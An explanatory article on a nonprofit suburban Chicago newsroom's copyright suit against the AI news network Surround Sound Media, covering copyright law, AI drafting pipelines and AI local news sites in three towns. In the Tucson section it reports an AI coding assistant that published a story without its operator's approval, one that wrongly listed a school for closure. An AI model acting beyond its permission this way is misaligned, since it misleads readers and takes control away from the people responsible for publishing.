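# The Record North Shore's copyright lawsuit against the AI news publisher Surround Sound Media

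## Copyright in news stories and how AI news sites are produced

The Record North Shore is a nonprofit newsroom in Wilmette, Illinois, that covers eight communities in Chicago's northern suburbs. The media blogger Dan Kennedy (2026) reported in *A nonprofit news outlet in Chicago's suburbs sues an AI competitor* that the Record sued Surround Sound Media in November 2026. Surround Sound uses AI to produce some 175 local news outlets, and the Record accused one of them, North Shore Weekly, of republishing its reporting and photographs. Surround Sound declined to comment on the suit but says its newsrooms combine AI with journalists, who have the final say over what appears.

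Most of the law that will decide the case is much older than AI.

### Facts and expression

US copyright law protects an author's expression, meaning the particular words and the author's selection and arrangement of the material. Anyone may use the facts in a news story, including facts that a reporter spent weeks uncovering.

In the leading ruling on copyright in facts, *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.*, Justice O'Connor (1991) wrote for the Supreme Court that Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had no copyright in its white pages listings. Names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. Rural lost even though Feist, a publisher of regional directories, had plainly copied the listings after Rural refused to license them. Feist hired people to check and extend the listings, but 1,309 of the 46,878 entries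 in its directory were still identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

The Court reasoned that copyright covers only original work, meaning work that an author made independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Facts never qualify, because the first person to report a fact has discovered it, not created it. O'Connor listed "news of the day" among the things nobody can own. Some lower courts had held, under a doctrine known as "sweat of the brow", that the labour of gathering facts earned a copyright in them, so a competitor had to gather them all over again. The Supreme Court rejected that doctrine. O'Connor granted that it may seem unfair for others to use a compiler's labour without paying, but replied that copyright exists to spread knowledge and rewards "originality, not effort".

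That is uncomfortable for a small newsroom, whose main investment is effort. But a news story is a good deal more than a phone book. The reporter chooses the words, decides what to lead with and what to leave out, and puts the rest in some order, and copyright covers those choices where they show some creativity. O'Connor's own example was an earlier case about President Gerald Ford's memoir: Ford could not stop others from repeating the historical facts in it, but he could stop them from copying his "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". She also cited a 1918 dispute between two wire services, in which the Court accepted that news articles can have copyright while the news in them is "the history of the day". (The Associated Press won that dispute anyway, on grounds outside copyright. Its modern descendant is the hot news claim, which concerns a competitor's taking of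 time-sensitive news gathered at another's expense.)

According to Kennedy, The Record may not be able to do much if North Shore Weekly rewrites its stories, whether with AI or by hand, and publishers have rewritten each other's stories for centuries. He thinks the photographs make an easier case.

### Proving that a site copied

Under *Feist*, a publisher that sues for infringement must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. Validity is rarely hard to prove for a news article because the law requires so little creativity, but the publisher must also have registered the article with the US Copyright Office before suing.

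Copying is where the difficulty lies. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Illinois, treats it as two separate questions. Chief Judge Sykes (2021), in *Design Basics, LLC v. Signature Construction, Inc.*, a dispute over floor plans for suburban houses, set them out:

- Did the defendant in fact copy the work, or did it arrive at something similar independently?
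- If it copied, did it take enough protected expression for the copying to be unlawful?

Direct evidence of copying is rare, so plaintiffs usually rely on access and similarity. Access means that the defendant had an opportunity to copy. At this stage, the similarity can be in anything, including facts, as long as independent work would not be expected to produce it. Sykes calls this "probative similarity". Errors and oddities are the best evidence. In *Design Basics, LLC v. Lexington Homes, Inc.*, an earlier Seventh Circuit case brought by the same owner of house plans, Judge Hamilton (2017) mentioned that mapmakers sometimes draw fictitious features into their maps, and that the inference of copying is "compelling" if one appears in a rival's map. In a news case, a misspelt name or a wrong date that first appeared in one paper and then in a rival's story could support the same inference.

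Independent creation is a complete defence, even if the two works are identical. Two stories can also be similar because they share a source, without either having copied the other. This matters a lot in local news, where outlets often work from the same police press release or council agenda.

A plaintiff can usually show access easily, by proving that someone sent the work to the defendant or that it circulated so widely that the defendant must have come across it. But in its 2017 ruling, quoted in the National Law Review, the Seventh Circuit held that a work's presence on a public website "cannot by itself justify an inference" that the defendant looked at it. An online newsroom would therefore want further evidence, such as server logs that record visits from the other company's software. Without such evidence, it would need to show a resemblance so striking that copying is the only plausible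 explanation.

Whether copying is unlawful depends on substantial similarity. The Seventh Circuit asks whether an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the defendant took protected expression "of substance and value". Only expression counts, so a rewrite can repeat every fact in the original and still be lawful. Feist won for this reason, even though it had copied more than a thousand listings, four of them invented.

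How similar a copy can be without infringing depends on how much of the original the law protects. In the house-plan cases, it protected very little. Every such plan has bedrooms near a bathroom and a kitchen near the dining room, and the court refused to let one firm own stock elements, or ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways. Sykes held that only a "virtually identical" plan would infringe. Newswriting has a similar problem, since there are few ways to write that police charged a certain man with a certain offence on a certain day. But neither ruling was about journalism, and both judges regarded the plaintiff as a "copyright troll" whose income came largely from litigation. The writer of a long feature also has far more choices than the designer of a tract house, so the "virtually identical" standard seems unlikely to apply to news in general, though it might come close to applying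 to a four-sentence police brief.

### Fair use

A defendant who has copied protected expression can still plead fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, names "news reporting" among its examples of purposes that may qualify. That is no blanket exemption for news publishers, because judges still have to weigh four factors, which librarians at the University of Rochester list in short form:

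1. The purpose and character of the use. A magazine that runs a portrait to illustrate a story about the sitter is using the picture for the very thing photographers license such pictures for, which counts against the magazine.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Courts recognise a greater need to spread factual works than fiction, so someone who copies from a report of a council meeting gets more latitude than someone who copies from a short story.
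3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used. GateHouse Media, a newspaper chain, sued The New York Times Co. over a Boston.com site that displayed the headlines and opening lines of local stories with links to the originals, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Media sues media over linking Web sites*. An opening line is short, but it may carry the most important part of a news story.
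4. The effect on the market for the original. The Chicago Tribune sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025, arguing that readers could bypass the newspaper and that it lost traffic and advertising revenue as a result (Axios' *Chicago Tribune sues Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025) has the details).

Most argument about AI and fair use concerns the purpose of the use, particularly whether it is "transformative". In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, the Supreme Court described a transformative work as one that alters the original with "new expression, meaning, or message". Read broadly, that description would cover a great many adaptations. The Court later narrowed it in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023).

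Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later Vanity Fair paid her $400 to let an artist work from one of the pictures, for one use only. The artist, Andy Warhol, made the illustration and then 15 more works from the same photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them, "Orange Prince", on the cover of a commemorative magazine, but Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning.

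The Court held, by seven votes to two, that new meaning alone is not decisive. Judges must ask whether, and to what degree, the copy has a further purpose or different character, and weigh that against considerations such as commercial gain. Otherwise the defence would override the owner's exclusive right to make derivative works, which include any form in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" the original. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portrait both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation had sold its version commercially. When a copy shares the original's purpose and is used commercially, the copier needs some other justification. Parody has one because a parodist must imitate the target to make the point.

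In *Warhol*, the justices considered only the purpose factor, and only for the licence to Condé Nast. They gave no opinion on whether Warhol was entitled to make the pictures in the first place. The digital-rights group EFF was reassured that the majority expressly reaffirmed *Campbell* and *Google v. Oracle*, two landmark decisions in favour of fair use. But *Warhol* seems to weaken the fair use defence of a commercial site that closely paraphrases a local story for readers in the same town, because both versions are meant to tell those readers the same news. Such a site would probably do better to argue that it took only facts, and so does not need a fair use defence.

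### From source to published story

There is no single design for an AI news site, but the basic machinery is fairly simple. Randi B. Hagi, in *AI-powered websites summarize, repost local journalism in Harrisonburg and beyond*, asked Daniel Graham, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, how someone might build one. Graham described an agent: a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) inside a piece of code called a harness. The model can only output text. The harness takes that output and uses it to operate tools, such as a web search. A typical story then goes through these steps:

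1. Software monitors a set of sources, which may be public records, press releases or other outlets' websites.
2. When something relevant appears, the software fetches the text and stores it, at least for as long as the model needs it.
3. The model drafts an article from the stored text.
4. A person checks the draft, or nobody does.
5. The site publishes it, perhaps with a picture.

Surround Sound says, in a statement that Kennedy quotes, that journalists set the agenda and choose the sources, AI tools "help monitor public records, identify developments and prepare drafts", and journalists then check the drafts against source material and edit them. The choice of source matters more to a copyright claim than any later step, because a draft based on a newspaper's article about a village meeting might copy from that article, while a draft based only on the village's minutes copies nothing from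 the newspaper.

Copying can happen at two points, one of which is when the software fetches an article. To give the article to a model, the software ordinarily copies it, usually in full. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their work, even if no reader ever sees the copy. Similarity is hardly in dispute at this point because the stored text is the article, so the argument will be about fair use.

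The output can also infringe, if the published story resembles the original closely enough. The plaintiff must show substantial similarity before fair use becomes an issue. For instance, an AI brief from the SignalNews network used quite different words to report the main fact of a Virginia newspaper's story, that the town of Bridgewater was buying four police vehicles, but included a low-resolution copy of the newspaper's photograph.

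Some 400 local newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging copying both in the collection of articles and in chatbot output. The papers, from 33 states, sued on June 24, 2026 and say that automated crawlers scraped articles from behind their paywalls, according to Mondaq's *AI copyright wars shift to Main Street*. They also say that the companies' chatbots can reproduce stories "verbatim or near-verbatim", according to Straight Arrow News' *Small newspapers take on Big Tech in AI battle*. OpenAI and Microsoft have claimed fair use in similar suits. In a case brought by a small Massachusetts outlet, OpenAI called its training "grounded in fair use", and Microsoft said that publishers cannot block transformative technologies "that do not replace their protected expression", according to NEPM's *WMass independent news outlet, sues OpenAI, Microsoft Copilot for theft of material* (2026).

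Those defences might not help a news site much, even if they succeed. They concern copies made to train a general-purpose model, not copies of new articles that a site makes to write its own versions. The Supreme Court said in *Warhol* that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a court would have to judge the use of the stored copy and the use of the published story separately.

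Using AI to write a story does not change whether the published text infringes copyright. Under the statute that Sykes quotes, "anyone who violates" the owner's exclusive rights is an infringer, whatever tools they used. The ordinary observer test compares the two texts, so it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote the later one. *Feist* allows a publisher to use a model to restate an article's facts in different words and a different order. If the model keeps the reporter's phrasing and structure, the publisher is exposed to the same claim as a human plagiarist would be, and an editor's approval before publication is no defence.

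## The lawsuit: The Record North Shore against Surround Sound Media

The Record is suing Surround Sound Media and Robert Kellman, reportedly its founder, in federal court. The details of the allegations and demands come only from Kennedy's post of November 17, 2026. He says the case is in "U.S. District Court" but doesn't say which district. He also doesn't give the filing date, the case number, the judge, the separate legal claims, or a list of the articles and photographs at issue.

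The district where the case is heard matters a little. Wilmette is in the Northern District of Illinois, where judges follow Seventh Circuit precedent, but copyright owners can also sue in a defendant's home district. A judge elsewhere would apply the same statute and Supreme Court rulings, but might use a different version of the similarity test.

### The two publishers

22nd Century Media, which ran 14 community newspapers and websites in the area, closed in March 2020 after 15 years. Three of its former editors, Joe Coughlin, Megan Bernard and Martin Carlino, launched The Record later that year with a crowdfunding campaign and backing from the Institute for Nonprofit News, as Robert Feder reported in *The Record debuts as news site for North Shore communities*. The Record started with Wilmette, Winnetka, Northfield, Kenilworth and Glencoe, and now also covers Highland Park, Highwood and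 Skokie.

Kennedy calls The Record "a substantial operation". It has four full-time staff and had revenues of $440,000 in 2025, which is substantial for a local start-up, though it has one full-time employee for every two communities it covers. Northwestern University's Local News Initiative recently featured it as a "Bright Spot". The Record North Shore says in its account of its founding that the editors planned to rely on reader funding.

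Surround Sound has far more outlets but not many more people. According to Kennedy's *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime* (2026), Maggie Scales, a reporter in Lexington, Massachusetts, found that 12 employees, whom the company calls "producers", look after its 175 outlets, or roughly 15 each.

The company describes its business model in an undated job advertisement, Surround Sound News' *News Producer (AI and Social)*. The advertisement calls local news a trusted product held back by a "staff heavy business model". The company plans to run "wholly owned" outlets on a single AI platform and sell them to advertisers as one network, to win a larger share of corporate advertising budgets. The job is full-time and remote, and open to people with no more than three years' experience, including recent graduates. The successful applicant would help launch and manage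 "dozens of new local news sites", run their social media accounts and review AI-generated articles before publication.

The Record set out to rely on its readers for funding, while Surround Sound wants to sell readers' attention to large advertisers. The two publishers could still harm each other, since a resident who gets the village news from North Shore Weekly has less reason to visit The Record or donate to it. Kennedy expects people in the industry to watch the case closely, because AI sites are moving into towns where journalists already cover the news, often for struggling independent start-ups.

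### Why The Record can sue Kellman as well

Incorporating a business generally protects its owners from the company's debts, but not from liability for their own wrongdoing, including copyright infringement. If Kellman copied The Record's work himself, or directed employees to copy it, he could be liable alongside the company. He might also be liable if he had the software set up to take articles from The Record's site, even if he never looked at any of them.

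Kellman could also be liable for copying by other people. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, a person is liable for someone else's infringement, even without knowing about it, if he had the right and ability to supervise it and a direct financial interest in it. The founder of a 12-person company could easily meet both conditions, but being the founder proves neither, since founders sometimes sell their shares or let others run the business. Kennedy does not report what part The Record says Kellman played.

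Naming an individual also has a practical advantage, because The Record could try to collect from Kellman if it won damages and the company could not pay.

### The allegations

The Record alleges that North Shore Weekly "systematically and improperly republished The Record's original reporting and photography". Kennedy's post has no side-by-side examples, and the word "republished" could cover several quite different things:

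- North Shore Weekly ran The Record's sentences as they stood, or nearly so.
- It published close paraphrases, meaning rewrites that change the words but keep the original's structure, selection or phrasing.
- It took the facts from The Record's stories and wrote them up afresh.
- It ran The Record's photographs.

The third of these is probably lawful under copyright, because anyone may use facts. Journalists generally use "original reporting" to mean the work of finding things out, which copyright does not protect, but the phrase can also mean the finished article, which copyright does protect.

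Showing that Surround Sound Media copied "systematically" would not be enough for The Record to win, because judges decide infringement work by work. The Record has to prove that the company took protected expression from particular articles or photographs. A pattern would still help, because one similar story might be a coincidence or the result of two outlets using the same press release, but thirty are harder to explain that way. A pattern would also support an argument that the copying was deliberate and will continue unless a judge stops it.

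Coughlin, now The Record's editor-in-chief, said in the paper's story about the suit that Surround Sound Media had used The Record's work "inappropriately and without authorization". He described the alleged copying as a threat to the work itself, to small publishers and to the community that depends on their information. Much of that harm is outside copyright law. A judge can award money for a copied photograph, but not for a town's loss of a reliable newspaper. The judge might, however, consider that loss as part of the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

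### What The Record wants

The Record is asking for an injunction against future infringement, the removal of its copyrighted material, and damages of up to $25,000 per incident.

An injunction is a court order, and a defendant who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. To get one, a copyright owner who wins its case must also show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would be inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction and that the public interest would not be harmed. The Record could argue that it publishes new stories every day and cannot keep suing over them, while Surround Sound could reply that it has taken down the disputed items and changed its methods.

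Any order would be hard to word because federal judges must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order simply to obey copyright law would be too vague. A ban on publishing The Record's photographs would be easy to write and check, but a ban on closely paraphrasing its articles would lead to a new dispute over every story. The judge might prefer to bar the company's software from collecting any text from The Record's site, which would be simpler to enforce but would cut the software off from facts that the company has a right to use. None of these orders would close North Shore Weekly or stop it from covering the same eight communities.

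The scope of removal depends on what counts as the material. Taking down a web page removes the copy that readers see, but if the company's software also stored the original article to draft from it, that copy would remain. Kennedy does not say whether The Record's demand covers stored copies.

The $25,000 figure may come from the legal maximum for each removal of a byline, photo credit or similar detail. The total would depend on how many incidents The Record could prove and how much the judge or jury thought each was worth. At the maximum, 18 incidents would come to $450,000, slightly more than The Record's revenue for 2025. That would also be a serious sum for a company with 12 employees.

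### The company's statement, and what could test it

Hilary Loewenstein, a Surround Sound official, told The Record by email that she had "no comment" on the suit. According to Kennedy, the company supplied a statement about how it works and gave an identical one to Scales, who had asked about its site in Lexington. The statement therefore describes the business in general and does not respond to The Record's allegations. In the part Kennedy quotes, the company says that journalists choose the sources and check AI drafts, but it neither admits nor denies using The Record's articles or pictures.

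The job advertisement supports the statement on one point, since the company told applicants that they would "review and refine" AI articles before these went live. It fits less well with the company's claim that journalists set the coverage agenda, because the company asks producers to "spot stories the AI didn't catch", which suggests that the software usually finds the stories and people fill in the gaps. The company also wants producers to catch errors, weak framing and anything that feels "off", and to make "quick editorial calls under tight timelines", but the advertisement does not mention checking for copied text. An editor who reads only the draft would probably miss copying anyway, because a well-written sentence from another newspaper does not look like a mistake.

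The workload also raises doubts. If each of the 175 outlets published three stories a day, each of the 12 producers would have about 44 drafts to check. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 11 minutes per story, with no time for social media or launching new sites. This is a reason to ask for the records, but it isn't evidence that producers skip the checks, because the real output could be much lower and the company might use freelancers.

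In federal lawsuits each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a stage called discovery. Several kinds of record would help here:

- The list of sources that the software monitors for North Shore Weekly. If it contained only village boards, school districts and police departments, that would support the company's emphasis on public records. If it contained The Record's web address, The Record would have strong evidence of access.
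- Logs of the pages that the software fetched. If the company uses an agent like the one described to Hagi, a developer can make its harness log every search and page, with the time. The Record could compare such a log with its own server records, though a lack of visits to its server would not settle the matter, because the text might have come from a newsletter or a search service.
- The instructions and text that the company gave to the model. These are probably the most useful records of all. An instruction to rewrite an attached Record article would leave little doubt about where the story came from, and if the attachment was a set of village minutes, the claim over that story would probably fail.
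- The editing history of each story. Most publishing systems record who opened a draft, what they changed and when they published it. If a producer spent twenty minutes on a draft and corrected three names, the company's description would look accurate. If a story went live ten seconds after the model finished it, nobody had checked it against anything.

Publication times would also help, but it is easy to read too much into them. If North Shore Weekly ran a story forty minutes after The Record did, it might have copied, or both outlets might have been waiting for the same vote. Material that only The Record had is better evidence. If a resident spoke only to The Record's reporter, the same quotation in North Shore Weekly cannot have come from public records. That would show where the story came from, but The Record would still have to show that its own expression was copied, since the resident's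 words are not the reporter's.

Some of these records may not last long, because many companies automatically delete logs after a few weeks or months. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for failing to do so. But this duty does not restore data the company had already deleted in the ordinary course of business.

Surround Sound's statement could also work against it. If journalists choose the sources and check each draft against them, then for any story based on a Record article, a journalist chose that article and had it at hand while editing. The company would then find it hard to claim that it did not know what its software was doing. If nobody checked the draft against the article, the company might have a better case that the copying was inadvertent, but its public description of its newsrooms would be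 wrong for that story. Inadvertent copying would still be infringement, though the damages could be lower.

### Articles and photographs

Kennedy doubts that The Record can do much about rewritten stories and expects an easier case over the photographs. Kennedy adds that word-by-word copying would be plagiarism and "might also be regarded as copyright violation". The wording about copyright is rather cautious. Plagiarism breaches journalistic ethics and is not in itself a ground for a lawsuit, but copying a substantial part of an article word for word is about as clear as a copyright claim over text can be, unless the copier has a good fair use defence. The difficulty Kennedy describes applies to thorough rewrites and, to a lesser degree, to close paraphrases.

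Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* similarly said that news organisations suing over AI training must show either that chatbots use their prose, not just their facts, or that the practice dilutes the market for human-made journalism. The first argument applies fairly directly to The Record's case. The second concerns the harm from copying, so it would help The Record resist a fair use defence, but only after it had shown that Surround Sound Media copied something protected. The Record might then have a stronger argument than most publishers, because North Shore Weekly publishes news of the same area every week, whereas a general chatbot competes with a local newspaper only occasionally.

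Photographs avoid most of these problems. Two reporters at the same board meeting may write similar opening sentences because the facts leave them little choice, but two photographers there will not capture the same gesture from the same angle at the same instant. If The Record's picture appears on North Shore Weekly, the company could hardly have produced it independently, and a judge can compare the two at a glance. The company also cannot say that it took only the facts, because it has reproduced the whole photograph.

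Ownership could still be a problem for the photograph claim. Local newspapers print many pictures their staff did not take, such as team photographs from schools, portraits from families and handouts from police departments. The Record would own the copyright in its employees' work, but it would normally need a written transfer or an exclusive licence to sue over a freelancer's picture. Permission to print a school's photograph would not entitle it to sue over that photograph. North Shore Weekly might also have received the same handout directly. The Record's best examples are therefore likely to be pictures its own staff took at events with no other photographer nearby.

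### What happens next

News coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention any formal response from the defendants or any ruling. The Record has 90 days from filing to deliver the court papers to each defendant. A defendant then normally has 21 days to respond. If it agrees to waive formal delivery, it has 60 days from the date The Record requested the waiver. Because The Record filed in November, the first response could come in December or not until early 2027. If a defendant failed to respond, The Record could ask for a default judgment.

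The defendants could file an answer that admits or denies each allegation and raises defences such as fair use. They could also first ask the judge to dismiss the case, possibly on the ground that the court has no authority over them. The AI music company Udio sought dismissal on that ground in April 2026, in a Chicago copyright suit brought by a group of songwriters. According to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* (2025), Udio argued that operating a website accessible nationwide is not enough to give an Illinois court jurisdiction. Surround Sound would find that argument harder to make if The Record sued in Illinois, because the company named North Shore Weekly after a group of Chicago suburbs and publishes news about them. Kellman might have a stronger argument, because a court needs a basis for jurisdiction over each defendant separately and his own connection to Illinois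 may be thinner than his company's.

The defendants could also argue that The Record has not described a valid claim. At this stage the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to infringement. Specific examples would matter a great deal because, if The Record attached its articles and North Shore Weekly's versions, the judge could compare them straight away and might dismiss the claim over any pair that had only facts in common. The Record could usually respond to such a motion by amending its complaint once without permission within 21 days, and could add more examples then.

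The Record could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the defendants while the case went on. To get one, it would have to show that it was likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Kennedy mentions a request for an injunction but does not say whether The Record wants one before trial.

If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the parties will agree on a timetable with the judge. Unless discovery is already under way, they will also begin to exchange records and question witnesses under oath, probably including Kellman and some of the producers. Either side could then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the evidence leaves no real dispute. A claim over a photograph that plainly appears on both sites would be a good candidate. Any remaining claims would go to trial unless the parties settled first, as most do in civil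 cases.

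## AI local news sites in Lexington, Harrisonburg and Tucson

At least one other newsroom has found what looks like its own reporting on a Surround Sound site. A few days before Kennedy wrote about the lawsuit, he described a reporter's similar findings in Lexington, Massachusetts. Other firms, and a few individuals working in their spare time, now also run AI local news sites, where a language model drafts all or most of the articles about a town or region.

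How these sites get their material largely determines whether another newsroom has grounds to complain. The Lexington site appears to have rewritten other outlets' stories and published them under its own byline. A network that covers Harrisonburg, Virginia, publishes summaries that link to the originals. A site in Tucson, Arizona, gets much of its news from recordings of public meetings.

### Lexington: rewritten stories

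The Lexington-Concord Courier is one of Surround Sound's 175 outlets. Maggie Scales of The Lexington Observer investigated it in November 2026 and documented several examples of Observer reporting that later appeared in the Courier. In his post on the lawsuit, Kennedy says that several Courier stories "appeared to have been rewritten versions" of Observer articles. Four days earlier, he had said more mildly that the Courier "picked up" Observer reporting.

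The difference matters because a publisher may use another's facts but may not closely paraphrase its articles. Kennedy's posts are decent evidence that the Courier used the Observer as a source, but weak evidence that it took any of the Observer's expression, because he doesn't name the stories or quote the two versions. He is also a critic of such sites, and Scales interviewed him for her article.

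Two newsrooms in different states have made nearly the same complaint about the same company. This hints that the cause is the outlets' shared software or its settings, rather than one producer's habits, but two complaints are few for so large a network.

Scales also objected to the Courier's byline, "By Lexington Concord Courier Staff". The site discloses that AI writes all its posts, but only on its "About" page. Scales thought readers who never opened that page might assume "staff" meant people. Surround Sound had not answered her questions when Kennedy first wrote about her findings. It later sent Scales the same statement it gave The Record.

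Unlike Surround Sound, the Lexington Observer bars AI from its everyday writing and reporting, on the grounds set out in *Our ethics and standards* that AI makes mistakes and weakens the newsroom's connections with people in the town. Because US copyright requires a human author, this policy lets the Observer claim copyright in its full articles, whereas Surround Sound might have trouble claiming passages that a model wrote.

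The Courier has AI competitors of its own. Scales found three other networks in Lexington, none of which claims to be a news outlet:

- Townbrief and GatherGov use AI to summarise government meetings.
- Nanopress gathers information from many sources, including news outlets, and turns it into a newsletter for each community.

Jesse Floyd, who edits The Belmont Voice in a neighbouring town, told Scales he thinks AI local news is "garbage". But the four networks are quite different from a copyright owner's point of view. The Observer has no copyright claim over a summary of a select board meeting, even if the summary is bad.

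Julia Binswanger and Violet Comber-Wilen of Billy Penn, a digital news outlet in Philadelphia, found AI sites that had copied the outlet's language almost word for word, according to Kennedy. They also found a New Jersey site with author pages for at least three real journalists, showing stories the journalists had not written and photographs of other people. One of the three, Ken Downey Jr., worked for Billy Penn's parent organisation, the public broadcaster WHYY. Kennedy does not connect any of these sites to Surround Sound.

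### Harrisonburg: summaries with links

SignalNews identifies the sources of its stories. Hagi, a reporter for the public radio station WMRA, found its Harrisonburg site while researching a story in the autumn of 2026. The homepage looked like a local news outlet's, but every article Hagi opened was an AI summary of a human reporter's work, with a link to the original. The sources included the Daily News-Record, the television station WHSV and the Northern Virginia Daily.

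One of those summaries concerned police cars in the town of Bridgewater. Lori D'Angelo of the Daily News-Record began her article by reporting that the town council had "unanimously passed a resolution Tuesday night" to buy four new police vehicles. SignalNews published its version the same day, under the byline "SignalNewsAI". According to its opening sentence, "a municipality" in Harrisonburg is getting ready to buy police vehicles. The second sentence introduces Bridgewater as "an entity involved in local services" that has announced plans to buy four police cars.

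The summary gets the number of cars right and muddles most of the rest:

- Bridgewater is a separate town, a few miles from Harrisonburg. The summary puts the purchase in Harrisonburg.
- The council has disappeared. A reader could easily take the unnamed municipality and the "entity" for two different bodies.
- D'Angelo reported a unanimous vote. In the summary it has become an announcement, so the reader doesn't learn that elected officials made the decision or that none of them opposed it.

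Perhaps the software has an instruction to mention the site's own city in the first sentence, which would explain the error about the place. Press Gazette's *Robot local news reporter confuses Enfield, Connecticut, with North London* describes similar confusion at a group of 15 British sites owned by Times Intelligence Media Group. One of the group's London sites ran a story about a school conversion in the American Enfield. Its Liverpool site covered a Utah mill permit, apparently because the company was called Anfield Energy and Anfield is a district of Liverpool. The group's terms promise that professional editors or journalists approve everything before publication, but an editor in Liverpool would surely have noticed that the mill was in Utah. Publishers' claims about their own checks, including Surround Sound's, therefore need some support from the articles themselves.

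The Bridgewater summary may be safer in copyright law because it is so vague. Its opening shares almost nothing with D'Angelo's except the basic facts, so the newspaper would struggle to show substantial similarity from those lines. A summary that kept the council, the vote and the evening in their original order would have been more useful to readers but slightly riskier for the publisher. The same reasoning does not protect the low-resolution copy of Daniel Lin's photograph, which reproduces the image itself and not just the facts it shows.

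XPR Media, a content distribution company in Florida, claims copyright at the bottom of each SignalNews site. Its marketing manager, Anna Hrábková, told Hagi that the teams behind XPR and SignalNews overlap but are not identical. She described SignalNews as a platform for local news and community information, and said the links in its AI "briefs" are there to help people discover the local journalist. SignalNews plans to let schools, universities, sports teams and journalists contribute their own material. It has no ads or paywall. Its operators do not intend to run ads and are still working out how to make money from it.

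One objection is that many people will read the summary without clicking the link. XPR's chief executive, Pablo Goldstein, has said the company sends about 50 million visits a month to publishers in its network, but according to Hrábková, the company's advertised figures leave out SignalNews. So there is no public evidence that the briefs either send readers to the Daily News-Record or keep them away.

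The newspapers also had no clear way to reach anyone at SignalNews. Derek Armstrong, the Daily News-Record's managing editor, said nobody from SignalNews had contacted the paper and that he didn't know who was behind it. The site's contact page listed "[CORRECTIONS EMAIL]", an unfilled placeholder, as the address for reporting errors. The network grew from about 25 sites to 182 while Hagi was looking into it.

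Patch, a long-established publisher of local news across the US, makes a similar argument for the AI newsletters it compiles from other outlets' stories. St. John of Patch told the Columbia Journalism Review that the company wants people to support local news, and that its software keeps sending readers to an outlet because the outlet is a good source. He admitted that the software sometimes confuses towns that share a name, such as Springfield. Outlets can opt out, but he said only two in the country had done so. That might mean that publishers value the links, or that few of them have thought about opting out.

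Hagi also asked whether SignalNews had a political purpose, and Hrábková said she was not aware of one. Partisan groups do run imitation local papers. According to Kennedy, Kali Bomeli of the Columbia Journalism Review counted more than sixty in Ohio around the 2026 election for governor.

### Tucson: public meetings

Tucson Daily Brief is a side project of Nicholas De Leon, who works as a senior reporter at the magazine Consumer Reports. His methods appear in some detail in The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026), which draws partly on emails with him. (Sam Ellis is an AI journalist whose work human editors review.) De Leon wanted to cover meetings that no reporter had written about, so he needed a source other than the press:

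1. Software turns the streamed audio of a public meeting into a transcript.
2. A language model drafts a report from the transcript.
3. De Leon reads the draft against the transcript, edits it and approves it for publication.

De Leon has said that the software can mangle Spanish-language names in its transcripts, which is a real drawback in Tucson. If a transcript has a name wrong, the draft will probably repeat the mistake, and he won't find it by comparing the two. He would have to know the name already or go back to the recording.

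Civic Sunlight, which sends out AI newsletters about local government, has also gotten a local name wrong. Its model transcribed Megunticook, a lake near its founders' homes, as "Megunticock", which amused subscribers, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. In a worse mistake, its newsletter in Concord, New Hampshire, wrongly reported that the city council had approved funding for two projects.

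De Leon labels each item to show how he made it. On a report about a Tucson City Council meeting, he names the model that drafted it and the person who edited it, and he notes on a food permit listing that no model was used. He also does some ordinary reporting. When people wondered whether Costco was coming to Oro Valley, a town north of Tucson, he asked the town, the developer and Costco, then used AI to help write the story. The town confirmed that it was in talks, which he could not have learned from a meeting transcript.

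De Leon's safeguards have failed at least once. The AI coding assistant he uses to run the site published a feature on proposed school closures without his specific approval. The feature included a school that the district had already removed from the list. De Leon withdrew the story and published a replacement at the same address, without a note about the earlier version. The assistant now needs his explicit approval before it changes anything that readers can see.

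The morning roundup, which draws on official releases and other outlets' reporting, still goes out without anyone reading it first. De Leon reviews the meeting reports, which borrow nothing from other journalists. From a copyright point of view, he is checking the wrong product, because only the roundup could repeat a newspaper's phrasing.

The meeting reports carry very little copyright risk because they are based on the meetings rather than on newspaper articles. A city might own the copyright in its meeting video, since only federal government works are automatically free of copyright, but it is unlikely to sue someone for reporting what its council did.

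The table sets the three sites side by side.

| | Lexington-Concord Courier | SignalNews Harrisonburg | Tucson Daily Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | Apparently some Lexington Observer articles; also public records, according to the company | Stories from local newspapers and broadcasters | Meeting audio and public records; other outlets' reporting for the roundup |
| Human check | Journalists check and edit drafts, according to the company | Hagi mentions none | De Leon checks meeting reports; nobody checks the roundup |
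| Link or credit | "Staff" byline; Kennedy mentions no credit to the Observer | Link to the original story | Labels on how he made each item |
| Known errors | None in Kennedy's account | Wrong place and missing council in the Bridgewater story | A school wrongly listed for closure; mangled names in transcripts |
| Copyright exposure | Depends on how closely the rewrites follow the Observer's wording and structure | Low for text as loose as the Bridgewater summary, much higher for the photograph | Very low for meeting reports, higher for the roundup |

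### Gallup: publishing without review

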